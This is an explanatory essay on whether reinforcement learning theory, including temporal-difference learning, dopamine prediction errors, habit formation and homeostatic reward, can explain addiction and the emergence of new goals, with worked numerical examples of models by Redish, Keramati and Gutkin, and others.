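# Whether reinforcement learning can account for addiction and the emergence of new goals

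## Reward, value and goals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn what to do from the consequences of its actions. The term refers both to a branch of computer science, whose methods have produced programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level, and to a family of theories about how animals and people learn. In both, the learner tries an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. Addiction is a hard test for these theories. Addictive drugs act on brain systems that appear to carry the learning signal, and people who use them often develop a powerful desire they did not have before. The theories should be able to explain where that desire came from.

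### Reward, policy and value

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever selects the actions, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with, which can include its own body. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent acts, the state changes and the agent receives a reward. The reward is a single number, which can be positive, negative or zero, rather than the apple or banknote that produces it. It need not feel pleasant, and the agent need not know that it exists. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each situation produces. For a chess program, it might give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

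Many rewards come late, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would do badly. It should maximise the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount on later ones. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward on the next step counts in full, the same reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, two steps later for 0.81, and twenty steps later for about 0.12. The value of a state is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward still to come from there, given the policy it follows. Actions have values in the same way. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers, illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because it leads to the coffee.

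A machine's designer writes its reward function, but it is an open question where the reward function of a bird or a person comes from. Haas describes two compatible proposals. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms that turn certain sensations, such as the taste of food, into reward. People may also adopt goals, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and their brains may then compute reward from how far they are from the goal. The second proposal reverses the usual order, since the reward would follow from the goal.

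### The temporal-difference rule

An agent could wait until all the rewards were in and only then correct its estimates, but that would be slow and would tax its memory. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by comparing one estimate with the next. Suppose Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%. A forecaster can mark Monday's figure down at once, without waiting for Saturday. In the same way, an agent that moves from one state to the next computes a prediction error:

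error = reward + discount factor × value of next state − value of current state

It then corrects the value of the state it has just left:

new value = old value + learning rate × error

The learning rate, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

Suppose an agent sees a light, presses a lever and gets a drop of juice worth a reward of 1. Its two states, "light on" and "lever pressed", both start with a value of 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trial, the step from light to lever gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the value of the light stays at 0. Then the juice arrives and the trial ends. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the lever state rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to lever gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of the light rises to 0.225, although no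 juice has ever come with the light itself.

| Trial | Error, light to lever | New value of light | Error when juice arrives | New value of lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.938 |

With more trials, the lever's value approaches 1, the light's approaches 0.9, and both errors approach 0. Learning then stops because the values change only when there is an error. If the juice now does not come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the lever's value drops from 1 to 0.5.

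Learning in animals also depends on surprise. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes the classic demonstration, known as blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, followed by the same food, and the rat learns nothing about the sound. Because the light already predicts the food, there is no prediction error for the rat to learn from.

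The paper is better known for its account of dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain neurons in the midbrain release across wide areas of the brain. In recordings from monkeys, most of these neurons fired a short burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After several days of training on a task much like the one above, they fired the burst at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When expected juice failed to come, firing fell below its resting rate at the time it was due. These responses match the errors in the worked example, which are positive for an unexpected reward, zero for an expected one and negative for a missing one. The burst at the light also fits, provided nothing predicts the light, because the step from a waiting state worth 0 to a light worth 0.9 gives an error of 0.81. Montague et al. (1996) had already proposed that dopamine carries this error and that the brain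 learns from it. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the hypothesis among the most influential in neuroscience, though animal experiments have also challenged it. If dopamine carries the error, a drug that releases dopamine might produce a false error signal, and Redish turned this idea into a model of addiction in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004).

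### Habits, plans and the devaluation test

The agent with the light and the lever is model-free. It stores a number for each state, or for each action in a state, but nothing about what the action leads to. A model-based agent also has a model of what each action leads to. It predicts the outcomes of its options, evaluates them and chooses accordingly, as a chess player does when working through the replies to a move.

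Model-based and model-free agents behave differently when the worth of an outcome changes. Suppose a maze has a left junction whose exits lead to boxes worth 4 and 0, and a right junction whose exits lead to boxes worth 2 and 3. An experienced agent turns left and collects 4. The experimenter then puts the agent directly into the best box, where it finds that the box is now worth only 1. A model-based agent can combine this discovery with its map and turn right on the next run to collect 3. A model-free agent stores values for turns, and those values haven't changed because it took no turns to reach the box. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, it goes left three more times, while its value for that first turn falls from 4 to 3.25 and then to 2.5, before the right turn looks better.

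Rats seem able to build such a map without reward. In a 1929 experiment, Blodgett let rats run a maze that contained no food. They appeared to learn little, but once he put food in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there from the start.

Psychologists make a closely related distinction between goal-directed action and habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) gives the common definition of habits as automatic behaviours that a stimulus triggers without any representation of a current goal. The usual way to tell the two apart is outcome devaluation. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. A day later they returned the lever, disconnected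 from the dispenser. The rats that had been ill pressed less than the others from the start. They had never pressed the lever and then felt sick, so on the usual reading they must have combined the knowledge that the lever brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad. Disconnecting the dispenser matters because rats that still received pellets could have relearned the value of pressing from experience.

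Adams then varied the amount of training. Rats trained with 100 rewarded presses still pressed less once the pellets lost their value, but rats trained with 500 kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same shift in 27 mice that worked for a chocolate or vanilla drink. On the main schedule, a press produced the drink only after an interval averaging 30 seconds. Some mice trained for two days and others, the overtrained group, for seven. Before each test, a mouse had 45 minutes of free access either to the flavour it had worked for or, as a control for fullness, to the other one. The briefly trained mice pressed clearly less after filling up on their own flavour, while the overtrained mice pressed about as much either way. The overtrained mice also pressed more than the others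 when the experimenters reversed the arrangement, so that the drink came by itself every 20 seconds and each press delayed it. When the researchers inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region long associated with habit, overtrained mice became sensitive to the outcome again.

Habits are harder to induce in people, at least in the laboratory. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, gave 107 students one or three days of practice at pressing keys for money, and then made one of the outcomes a loss. The extra training made no difference, and most participants adjusted to the loss. Three earlier attempts to replicate a rare positive result, with snacks as the outcome, had also failed. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three further experiments in which overtrained participants slowed down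 as much as others once pressing began to reduce the chance of reward.

Some people in such studies do keep responding, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found this more often among those who had misunderstood the instructions or for whom the devaluation had worked poorly. Someone who has eaten enough crisps for now may also keep responding to get a packet for later. They are pursuing a goal, but their behaviour would be classified as a habit under this test. Continued drug use is ambiguous in the same way. A person who keeps using a drug after losing a job because of it may be acting from habit, or may still value the drug.

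A positive test for habit also does not establish the mechanism. It shows only that the learner keeps responding after the outcome has lost its worth. Model-free learning is a hypothesis about what the learner stores. Stored values would produce this behavior, but so would a direct link from stimulus to response with no value attached.

### What it means for a goal to change

In these experiments, psychologists use "goal" to mean an outcome that the agent represents and acts to bring about. Writers on reinforcement learning often use the word more loosely, so "the goal changed" can mean quite different things when said of, for example, a woman who starts to smoke.

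A smoker's reward function may change. After months of nicotine, the same cigarette may produce more reward than it used to, or a good meal may produce less. Whether some of these differences count as changes in the reward function depends on how a theorist defines it. Schultz and colleagues point out that the worth of a stimulus to an animal varies with the animal's internal state; water is worth more to a thirsty animal. A theorist can say that thirst gives the animal a new reward function, or that thirst is an input to a fixed one.

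A smoker's learned values can change while her reward function stays the same. When she learns that the corner shop sells cigarettes, she begins to feel drawn to the shop. This is ordinary learning about means. In philosophers' terms, which Haas adopts, she has gained an instrumental desire, which serves another desire, rather than an intrinsic desire, which is for something wanted for its own sake.

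The outcomes a smoker represents and pursues may change. At first she smoked only to join her friends outside, but now she thinks about cigarettes, plans her breaks around them and wants them for their own sake. It is fair to call this a new goal, meaning an outcome that she now pursues for its own sake and did not before. A habit, however strong, would not qualify, because someone who lights up without noticing is not aiming at anything.

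Her considered preferences, meaning what she endorses on reflection, may also change. She may come to think that smoking is a good thing to want. Or she may want cigarettes but wish she did not, in which case her pursuits have changed without a change in her considered preferences.

Some theories define goals in terms of reward. The "reward hypothesis", widely cited in computer science, holds that all of an agent's goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of reward. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, whose theory Haas discusses, identifies an intrinsic desire for something with the capacity to represent that thing as a reward. On either view, changing an agent's reward function comes close to changing its goals by definition. It seems better to define reward and goals separately and use evidence to determine how they are connected, especially because researchers dispute whether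 even a trained artificial agent seeks reward.

### Addiction and the questions it raises

Addiction here means a pattern of drug use in which a person takes more than they meant to, craves the drug, continues despite harm, and tends to relapse (return to the drug after stopping). The clinical definition is wider. Seriès lists eleven criteria in *Examples of Reinforcement Learning Models applied to Computational Psychiatry*, including failed attempts to cut down, neglected obligations, tolerance (needing larger doses) and withdrawal symptoms. Meeting two within twelve months is enough for a diagnosis, and meeting more indicates a more severe case. A person can therefore be diagnosed without craving the drug, so a diagnosis alone does not show that they have a new goal.

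The first question is whether a change in reward can change what an agent pursues, as well as what it has learned about how to get it. The second is whether addiction is an example of this, or is closer to a habit or a corrupted prediction. The third is whether any account based on reward can explain a desire for something that has never been rewarding.

The temporal-difference rule as it stands has most trouble with the last of these. Suppose all values start at 0, and a state has only ever led to zero reward and to other states with the same history. The error on leaving it is always 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its value stays at 0 however often the agent passes through. A state the agent has never visited gets no update. A desire for either kind of state would have to arise some other way, such as from a nonzero starting value or a resemblance to something that did bring reward. A model-based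 agent could also predict an outcome it has never experienced and find that its reward function already scores that outcome highly. The desire would then be new, although the reward function had not changed.

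## Models in which drugs corrupt the learning signal

Under the temporal-difference rule, an agent stops learning about a reward once it predicts that reward correctly. Redish built a model of addiction on the idea that drugs prevent this. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, by blocking its removal from the gaps between neurons, while nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly. If dopamine carries the prediction error, a dose of cocaine should produce a positive error even when it was as good as the user expected. The user would then learn from every dose that the drug is better than expected.

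### A surge that prediction cannot cancel

Redish represents the drug's effect on dopamine as a surge, D, which enters the error whenever the agent receives the drug. Without discounting, the rule becomes:

error = the larger of (reward + value of next state − value of current state + D) and D

The expression in brackets is the ordinary prediction error with the surge added. Redish uses the function "max" to make the lone D at the end a floor, so the error after a drug cannot fall below D, however high the current value is. Natural rewards still follow the ordinary rule. The drug also has an ordinary reward, which the agent learns to predict like any other. That reward accounts for early use, and the surge accounts for the gradual move to compulsive use.

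Suppose a drug has a reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025, as in Redish's simulations. Let the learning rate be 0.1, with no discounting and nothing of value after the drug. The first dose gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 + 0.025 = 1.025, so the value of the state that leads to the drug rises from 0 to 0.1025. The second dose gives an error of 0.9225, and the errors keep shrinking as they would for food. After 36 doses, the value has just passed 1, the drug's actual reward. From then on, the error stays at its floor of 0.025, so each dose adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to the value, and this step never shrinks. After another 200 doses, the value exceeds that of a natural reward of 1.5.

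| Times received | Value of drug, with the floor | Value of drug, without the floor | Value of a natural reward of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.977 |
| 36 | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.466 |
| 100 | 1.162 | 1.025 | 1.500 |
| 236 | 1.502 | 1.025 | 1.500 |
| 1,000 | 3.412 | 1.025 | 1.500 |

The value grows without limit only because of the floor. Without it, the value would settle at 1.025, where the error is 1 + 0 − 1.025 + 0.025 = 0. The drug would then be equivalent to a slightly larger natural reward, however long the agent used it.

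Even if cocaine adds dopamine, it does not follow that the brain cannot offset the addition by predicting it. Dopamine neurons could in principle fire less when a fully expected dose arrives, cancelling some of the surge. Redish mentions, in a different context, that their firing drops much less for a missing reward than it rises for an unexpected one. That would limit how much they could cancel, but it would not set an exact floor on the learning signal.

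### How the simulated user behaves

Redish let a simulated agent choose between a path to the drug and a path to a rival reward, which ranged in size from 0 to 3. The agent was more likely to take the path with the higher value, so a large enough rival reward drew it away from the drug. But an agent that had taken 750 to 1,000 actions chose the drug more often than one that had taken 250 to 500, even when the rival reward was the same. Redish compares the rival reward to the vouchers that some treatment programmes give people for staying off cocaine. These programmes have had some success, and the model implies that they should work best early in a person's drug use.

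Redish also attached a cost to each choice. As the cost rose, the agent chose both the drug and a natural reward less often, but demand for the drug fell about half as steeply (slopes of −0.8 for the drug and −1.5 for the natural reward, each relative to the number of choices at zero cost). Economists call demand inelastic when it responds weakly to price. In the model, demand for the drug becomes more inelastic with use because the drug's value keeps rising while its cost stays the same, whereas demand for food does not. On Redish's reading, the economists' theory of rational addiction implies no such difference between drugs and food.

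The most distinctive of the model's other predictions is that drugs should not show blocking. With cocaine, the prediction error is always at least D, so a rat that already expects the drug because of a light should still learn about a sound that accompanies the light. The model also predicts a dopamine burst at the cue, as with natural rewards, and a second burst at the drug that persists even in experienced animals. Every further dose should raise the drug's value, even one smaller than the animal expected. Redish, who proposed the model, reports in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) that most rats did show blocking with drugs and a minority did not.

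Redish doubted from the start that any brain stores a value that grows without limit ("I find this highly unlikely"). As a remedy, Redish proposed multiplying every reward and every dopamine surge by a factor for dopamine's effectiveness, which shrinks by 1% with each dose. Simulations with this factor behaved much as before, but all values stayed finite.

In the worked example, adding the factor makes the drug's value level off at about 1, and after 100 doses it is about 0.9. By then, a natural reward that used to be worth 1.5 is worth only 0.55 once the agent has relearned it. The agent still prefers the drug because the floor protects the drug's value while the alternatives lose theirs. Addiction in this version comes from other rewards becoming less attractive, rather than from the drug becoming ever more so.

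The model accounts less well for relapse. If the agent seeks the drug and finds none, there is no reward and no surge, so the error equals minus the current value. At a learning rate of 0.1, seven such trials more than halve the drug's value, and a few dozen nearly erase it. But in animals and people, the old behaviour can return quickly after it has apparently stopped. Redish concedes that simple decay does not explain this and suggests that a learner may come to treat the situation without the drug as a new state, which would leave the old value unchanged.

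### Lasting changes to the rest of learning

The surge ends soon after the dose, but some effects of cocaine last for months. *Silencing the critics* (Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, 2008) models these lasting effects using a form of reinforcement learning called the actor–critic architecture. The critic stores the values of states and computes the prediction error. The actor stores a propensity for each action in each state, and raises or lowers it by the same error. The paper compares the actor to a player and the critic to a coach.

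They started with recordings from rats that had received cocaine one to three months earlier. The rats learned that one odour signalled sucrose and another signalled bitter quinine, and had to respond to the first and hold back on the second. Neurons in the ventral striatum, the lower part of a deep brain region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, fired differently to the two odours in untreated rats but not in cocaine-treated rats. In the treated rats, neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, which researchers associate with habit, distinguished the odours slightly better than usual. These rats learned the task, but they adapted less often when the experimenters swapped the meaning of the odours.

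Takahashi and colleagues take the ventral striatum to be the critic and the dorsolateral striatum to be the actor. If the critic fails so badly that it gives every state the same value, the values in the error cancel out:

error = reward + value of current state − value of previous state = reward

With the critic broken, prediction can no longer reduce the error. If the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a working critic would raise the actor's propensity by 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081, for a total that never exceeds 1. With the broken critic, the propensity rises by 0.1 every time and reaches 5 after fifty rewarded actions, unless the brain imposes a lower maximum. This produces a very strong habit that resists reversal. The same agent would fail at tasks where an early action is rewarded only several steps later, because the actor gets no signal that the early action was good.

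The recordings are also consistent with a different fault, in which the prediction error is missing and some other system guides behaviour. Takahashi and colleagues point out that recordings from dopamine neurons could distinguish this fault from a damaged critic. They lean towards a damaged critic because drug-treated animals still learn, and seem especially sensitive to delay and to the size of immediate rewards.

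This mechanism is not specific to drugs, however. The rats were working for sucrose, and a broken critic would strengthen a sucrose habit as readily as a cocaine habit. The effect may be strongest for drugs because their reward is immediate and their harm delayed, but the model needs another assumption to explain why a person with this damage pursues cocaine rather than sweet food.

Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, tried to explain both why the drug becomes more attractive and why other rewards become less so. They kept the surge and the floor but had the agent measure every reward against a baseline, which it subtracts from each error. In a healthy agent, the baseline is the average reward per action. Each dose of cocaine raises it slightly above that average, and each natural reward lets it drift back. Once the drug's value is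 high enough for the floor to apply, the error is D minus the baseline, so the value stops rising when the baseline reaches D and falls if the baseline goes higher. In the simulations, the drug's value rose over many hundreds of doses and then declined somewhat.

Because the error now reaches zero, this agent does show blocking with cocaine. The raised baseline also shrinks the errors that natural rewards produce. Since the baseline is subtracted at every step spent waiting, after long drug use the agent more often chooses a small reward now over a large one later. In another simulation, the agent had to accept a shock to get its reward. The shock always deterred it from sucrose but stopped deterring it from cocaine after prolonged use.

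In that simulation, the shock came before the drug. If the punishment instead follows the drug, the floor can make the drug's value rise. Suppose that in Redish's original model, the drug from the worked example always leads to a state worth −10. On the first dose, the expression in brackets is 1 − 10 − 0 + 0.025 = −8.975. The floor replaces this with 0.025, so the drug's value goes up. An agent that suffered terribly after every dose would learn to want the drug from the beginning. Dezfouli and colleagues, whose model shares the problem, call this prediction questionable and suggest replacing the floor with something softer or letting punishment act through a pathway other than dopamine.

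### When levels of control disagree

Many people who use drugs heavily judge the drug to be bad for them and take it anyway. An agent with one value for each action can't have this conflict. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) therefore models an agent with several levels of control, each of which stores its own values. The top level handles abstract plans, such as making tea, lower levels handle the steps of the plan, such as boiling water, and the bottom level handles individual movements. To learn faster, a lower level computes its error partly from the value that the level above has already learned. The paper links this arrangement to a chain of dopamine connections that runs from the ventral to the dorsal striatum.

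A drug adds a surge of size D to the error at every level. The error has no minimum, so each value eventually settles, at a point D higher than the value one level up. For example, if a drug has a reward of 10 followed by a punishment of 16, the top level correctly values it at −6. If D is 2, the levels below settle at −4, −2, 0 and +2. The plan to take the drug therefore has a negative value, while the movements that carry it out have a positive one. If food replaces the drug, D is 0 and all five levels settle at −6.

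The level in control determines which value governs behaviour, and Keramati and Gutkin assume that this is the level with the most certain estimates. Early on it is the top level, which learns quickly because it has few steps to learn about. After long practice it is the bottom level, whose estimates are finer. A new user who suffers for taking the drug therefore stops, while someone with a long history carries on against their own judgement. Keramati and Gutkin see this as an advantage over the earlier models, in which punishment straight after the drug has no effect even on a novice. Their agent also shows blocking, provided the initial training lasts long enough for every level to finish learning. Relapse no longer requires relearning, because the low-level values persist during abstinence, when the upper levels are in control, and govern behaviour again if stress or a fresh dose weakens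 that control.

Under the model, if a rat has had long experience with cocaine and experimenters then start to punish it for taking the drug, the cocaine cue should soon push dopamine below its resting level in the ventral striatum while still raising it in the dorsolateral striatum. This result would be hard to explain otherwise. The prediction assumes that the brain treats punishment simply as negative reward, which researchers dispute.

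The hierarchy originally had no discounting, although people who are dependent on drugs tend to discount the future steeply. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Palod, Baths and colleagues, 2025) adds discounting. Using the same discount factor at every level would make the value of food differ between levels for no good reason, because one step of a plan takes as long as several movements. The model therefore adjusts the factor to the length of the steps. If each action splits into two at the level below, a factor of 0.9 at the top becomes about 0.95 in the middle and 0.97 at the bottom.

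The simulated agent chose between food worth 15 and a drug worth 15 that was followed by a punishment of 10. The drug also added a surge of 3 to the error. The agent chose the drug more often when a lower level was in control. At every level, it also chose the drug more often as the overall discount factor fell from 1 to 0.8 and then 0.6. Discounting shrinks both rewards, and shrinks the later punishment further, but it does not shrink the surge. When the food came one step later than the drug, the lower levels always preferred the drug.

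The values are consistent only if each level has information about how many steps away the reward is, which Palod and colleagues admit may be biologically implausible. They have not yet compared the model's discounting with patient data. The result shows how impatience and a corrupted error could reinforce each other, but other evidence is needed to determine whether impatience comes before drug use or results from it.

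### The habit theory and the catalogue of failures

These models support the habit theory of addiction, which Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins set out in 2005. On this theory, people first take a drug as a goal-directed action, because they expect and want its effects. With repetition, drug cues come to trigger drug-taking directly, and people continue even when the drug is no longer worth it to them. Drugs bring on this change faster and more firmly than natural rewards do. Control of drug-taking passes from the ventral striatum to the dorsolateral striatum.

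A model-free agent partly fits this description, because it cannot adjust immediately when an outcome loses its value. But while an ordinary habit of pressing a lever for pellets reflects what the pellets were once worth, a drug habit in the models with a surge reflects a value that the drug's reward never justified. Another model, by Piray and others (2010), focuses on the handover from planning to habit. In it, drugs disrupt the planning system and speed up the habit system. Whether people with addictions act out of habit has to be tested in laboratory studies of people.

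There are reasons for caution even before those tests. In 2004 Redish noted that people with addictions find drugs in very flexible ways, and that an "action" in the model need not be a simple movement. The later essay gives the example of someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs, which is not a well-practised routine. Redish also mentions a teenager who plans to take up smoking because of a false belief that it will look cool.

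Cases like these led Redish, Jensen and Johnson, in *A unified framework for addiction* (2008), to treat addiction as a symptom with many possible causes rather than a single disease. In Redish's summary, each existing theory describes a different way decision-making can fail. A surge of dopamine may inflate the value of the drug, or control may pass to habit too soon. Planning may rely on wrong expectations or give too little weight to the future. In homeostatic theories, drugs shift a level that the body tries to maintain. Two people with the same pattern of use may need different treatments. Clinicians would need specially designed tests to identify the failure in each person, because they could not do so from long use alone.

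The framework also covers addictions without a drug. In 2007, the same three authors and Kurth-Nelson had proposed a model of gambling in which a win raises the value of the situation, but a loss leads the gambler to conclude that this was a different kind of situation. The value of the original situation therefore never comes down, and the gambler can lose for months and still expect to win when the circumstances look right.

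A catalogue this broad is hard to refute as a whole because almost any pattern of drug use will match some entry. But each entry can be tested separately, and the catalogue can explain why only some animals in an experiment behave as a given model predicts. It also means that the surge model could be correct for only a minority of people.

### What a single number leaves out

In *The utility of a latent-cause framework for understanding addiction phenomena*, Pisupati, Langdon and colleagues (2024) credit model-free models with explaining why drug cues have such high value and why drug use is hard to resist, and with tying both facts to dopamine. But they argue that these models miss several central features of addiction. Most of their objections arise because a model-free agent compresses its experience into one number per state or action. People crave something in particular, such as a cigarette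 or a drink, but that number doesn't specify which reward it represents. Such an agent also can't plan how to get a drug in a city it has never visited.

Their other objection is that most of these models don't explain relapse after years of abstinence. In these models, values go down by the same process that raised them, so a long enough run of bad experiences should erase the pull of the drug.

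Pisupati and colleagues propose instead that people group their experiences by hidden, or "latent", causes, which can be anything from a type of object to a stressful period of life. Someone's early, enjoyable experiences with a drug belong to one such cause. When tolerance sets in or harm mounts and the person stops, their experiences change so much that they assign the new ones to a new cause, which leaves what they first learned intact. Later, an old friend, a familiar mood or the passing of time may lead them to infer that the original situation is back, and the old expectations return. This would explain why some people chase a first high that they haven't felt for years. Because each cause links cues to specific outcomes, the person expects that particular drug.

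So far the proposal rests on existing findings and an illustrative simulation. It extends the idea behind the gambling model, in which losses lead to a new classification rather than a lower value. It also restores the representation of the drug as an outcome, which the surge models removed. However, the learner is more complicated, and the model can more easily fit any result because two people with different histories could attribute the same events to different causes.

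### Inflated value or new goal

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but not that the mechanism operates in anyone's brain, particularly when the modeller has chosen the size of the surge. In different models, an agent may put up with punishment for a drug because the drug's value has grown without limit, because it has reached a high but finite level, or because small surges have added up across levels of control. A rat that crosses an electrified grid to reach cocaine is consistent with all three explanations. Researchers could distinguish between them by testing, for example, whether drugs show blocking, whether long drug use dulls other rewards, and where in the striatum a drug cue raises dopamine.

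In the models with a surge, the drug changes a stored value. The agent works harder for the drug, gives up more for it and accepts more harm. But it doesn't represent the drug as an outcome, so it has an inflated value rather than a new goal. Keramati and Gutkin call the top of their hierarchy "cognitive" because its actions are abstract, but the values there come from the same model-free learning as those at the bottom.

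An inflated value may come closer to being a new goal in an agent that both plans and stores values. Pisupati and colleagues mention models in which a planner simulates a few steps ahead and then uses stored, model-free values to score the state it reaches. Such a planner could simulate getting the drug, give it a greatly inflated score and devise new ways to get it. It would be hard to deny that the drug had become one of its goals. A planner that used the values at the top of Keramati and Gutkin's hierarchy would reject the drug, because the drug's value is lowest there. Whether a corrupted learning signal creates a new goal therefore depends on which values the planner uses, and the surge models do not specify this.

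These models bear on whether something can become attractive without ever having been rewarding. If the drug's reward in the worked example is set to 0 and the surge is kept, the error is 0.025 on every dose, and after 400 doses the drug's value reaches 1, the same as that of a natural reward of 1. An agent could therefore become strongly attracted to something that never rewarded it, as long as it kept receiving it. But the surge raises the drug's value in place of reward, and a drug that the agent has never taken produces neither.

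## Models in which the agent's state changes what is rewarding

In most of the models with a surge, a drug's reward stays the same with repeated use, but the agent learns a wrong estimate of it. Other theorists have proposed that the reward itself changes, because drug use alters the user's state much as thirst does. An outcome could then become more attractive, or turn from punishing to rewarding, without any error in learning.

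### Past use and present worth

Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed the opponent-process theory in 1974. In this theory, a drug triggers a pleasant response, the a-process, and the body counters it with an unpleasant one, the b-process, which pulls mood back towards normal. With repeated use the b-process grows stronger and lasts longer, while the a-process stays the same, so the user gets less pleasure from each dose and feels worse when it wears off.

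Suppose the a-process adds 10 to a person's mood while the drug is active, and the b-process subtracts 2 and lingers afterwards. A new user feels +8 on the drug and −2 after it. If the b-process grows to 8, the same person feels +2 on the drug and −8 after it. The drug is now less pleasant but more worth taking, because a dose during withdrawal lifts mood by 10, from −8 to +2, whereas the first dose lifted it by only 8, from 0 to +8. The motive to feel better is innate, and the theory assumes that the b-process grows.

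George Koob and others later linked the a-process to dopamine and the brain's opioids, and the b-process to CRF, a stress-related messenger. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, defend a rival theory and object that if distress drove addiction, relieving the distress would have to end it. People often relapse months after withdrawal has passed, and withdrawal from cocaine can be mild and short. CRF is also a doubtful marker of distress, since pleasant food triggers its release and rats will seek out stimulation of it in some brain areas. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to escape withdrawal but deny that addiction requires it.

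The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described a similar pattern in 1988 without referring to the brain. In their theory of rational addiction, a person's satisfaction depends on both current and past use. For example, if past use has built up a stock S, using today might add 1 + 0.5 × S to satisfaction, while the stock lowers satisfaction by S through poor health and lost work, whether or not the person uses. A newcomer with a stock of 0 gains 1 by using. At a stock of 4, satisfaction is 3 − 4 = −1 on a day with the drug and −4 on a day without it. The person is worse off than if they had never started, but now gains 3 by using instead of 1. The same formula applies at both stocks, and in that sense the person's tastes have not changed.

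The formula already specifies how valuable the drug will be after any history of use, including for someone who has never tried it. It does not explain why past use makes present use more valuable, because the modeller built that effect into the formula as an assumption.

The theory also assumes that people plan consistently, which requires the same discount factor for every day of delay. Redish points out that people and animals discount differently. Their curves are closer to reward ÷ (1 + k × delay), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day and a smoker must choose between a cigarette worth 10 and a health benefit worth 15 that comes a day later. Ten days before the cigarette is available, it is worth 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 and the benefit is worth 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25. Once it is available, the cigarette is worth 10 and the benefit 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5. The smoker can therefore sincerely plan to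 refuse the cigarette and then smoke it.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Living bodies hold variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on this fact, in which animals act to reduce drives that arise from bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the idea into a definition of reward. Drive measures how far the body is from its set point, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

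reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose drive is the square of the deficit, and each dose of some substance reduces the deficit by 4.

| Deficit before the dose | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 | +64 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | +16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The dose is the same in every row, but its reward is four times as large at a deficit of 10 as at a deficit of 4. At a deficit of 0, the dose is a punishment because it overshoots the set point. In general, a dose is worth taking only if the deficit is more than half the size of the dose.

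When the agent has several needs, its drive combines the deviations. One version that fits Keramati and Gutkin's conditions raises each deviation to the fourth power, adds them up and takes the square root, which for a single need gives the squared deficit again. An animal with a water deficit of 10 and no other need gets a reward of 64 from a drink of 4. If it also has a food deficit of 10, the same drink gives a reward of only about 35. This matches experiments in which one strong need weakens interest in outcomes that serve another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The squared drive also makes the agent cautious, so that it prefers a guaranteed dose to a gamble with the same average dose. At a deficit of 10, a guaranteed dose of 4 gives a reward of 64, while an even chance of 8 or nothing gives 48 on average.

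Keramati and Gutkin prove that, provided the agent discounts later rewards, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that best keeps the body near its set points. The agent loses reward when its drive rises and gains the same amount when its drive falls again, so without discounting the two cancel. If drive is the square of the deficit, an agent that lets a deficit of 10 grow to 20 before removing it collects −300 and then +400. Its total is 100, the same as if it had removed the deficit at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward counts for less, and the agent loses 40 for each step it spends at a drive of 400. Steep discounting may help to keep people on drugs, but in this model an agent without discounting would have no reason to correct a deficit promptly.

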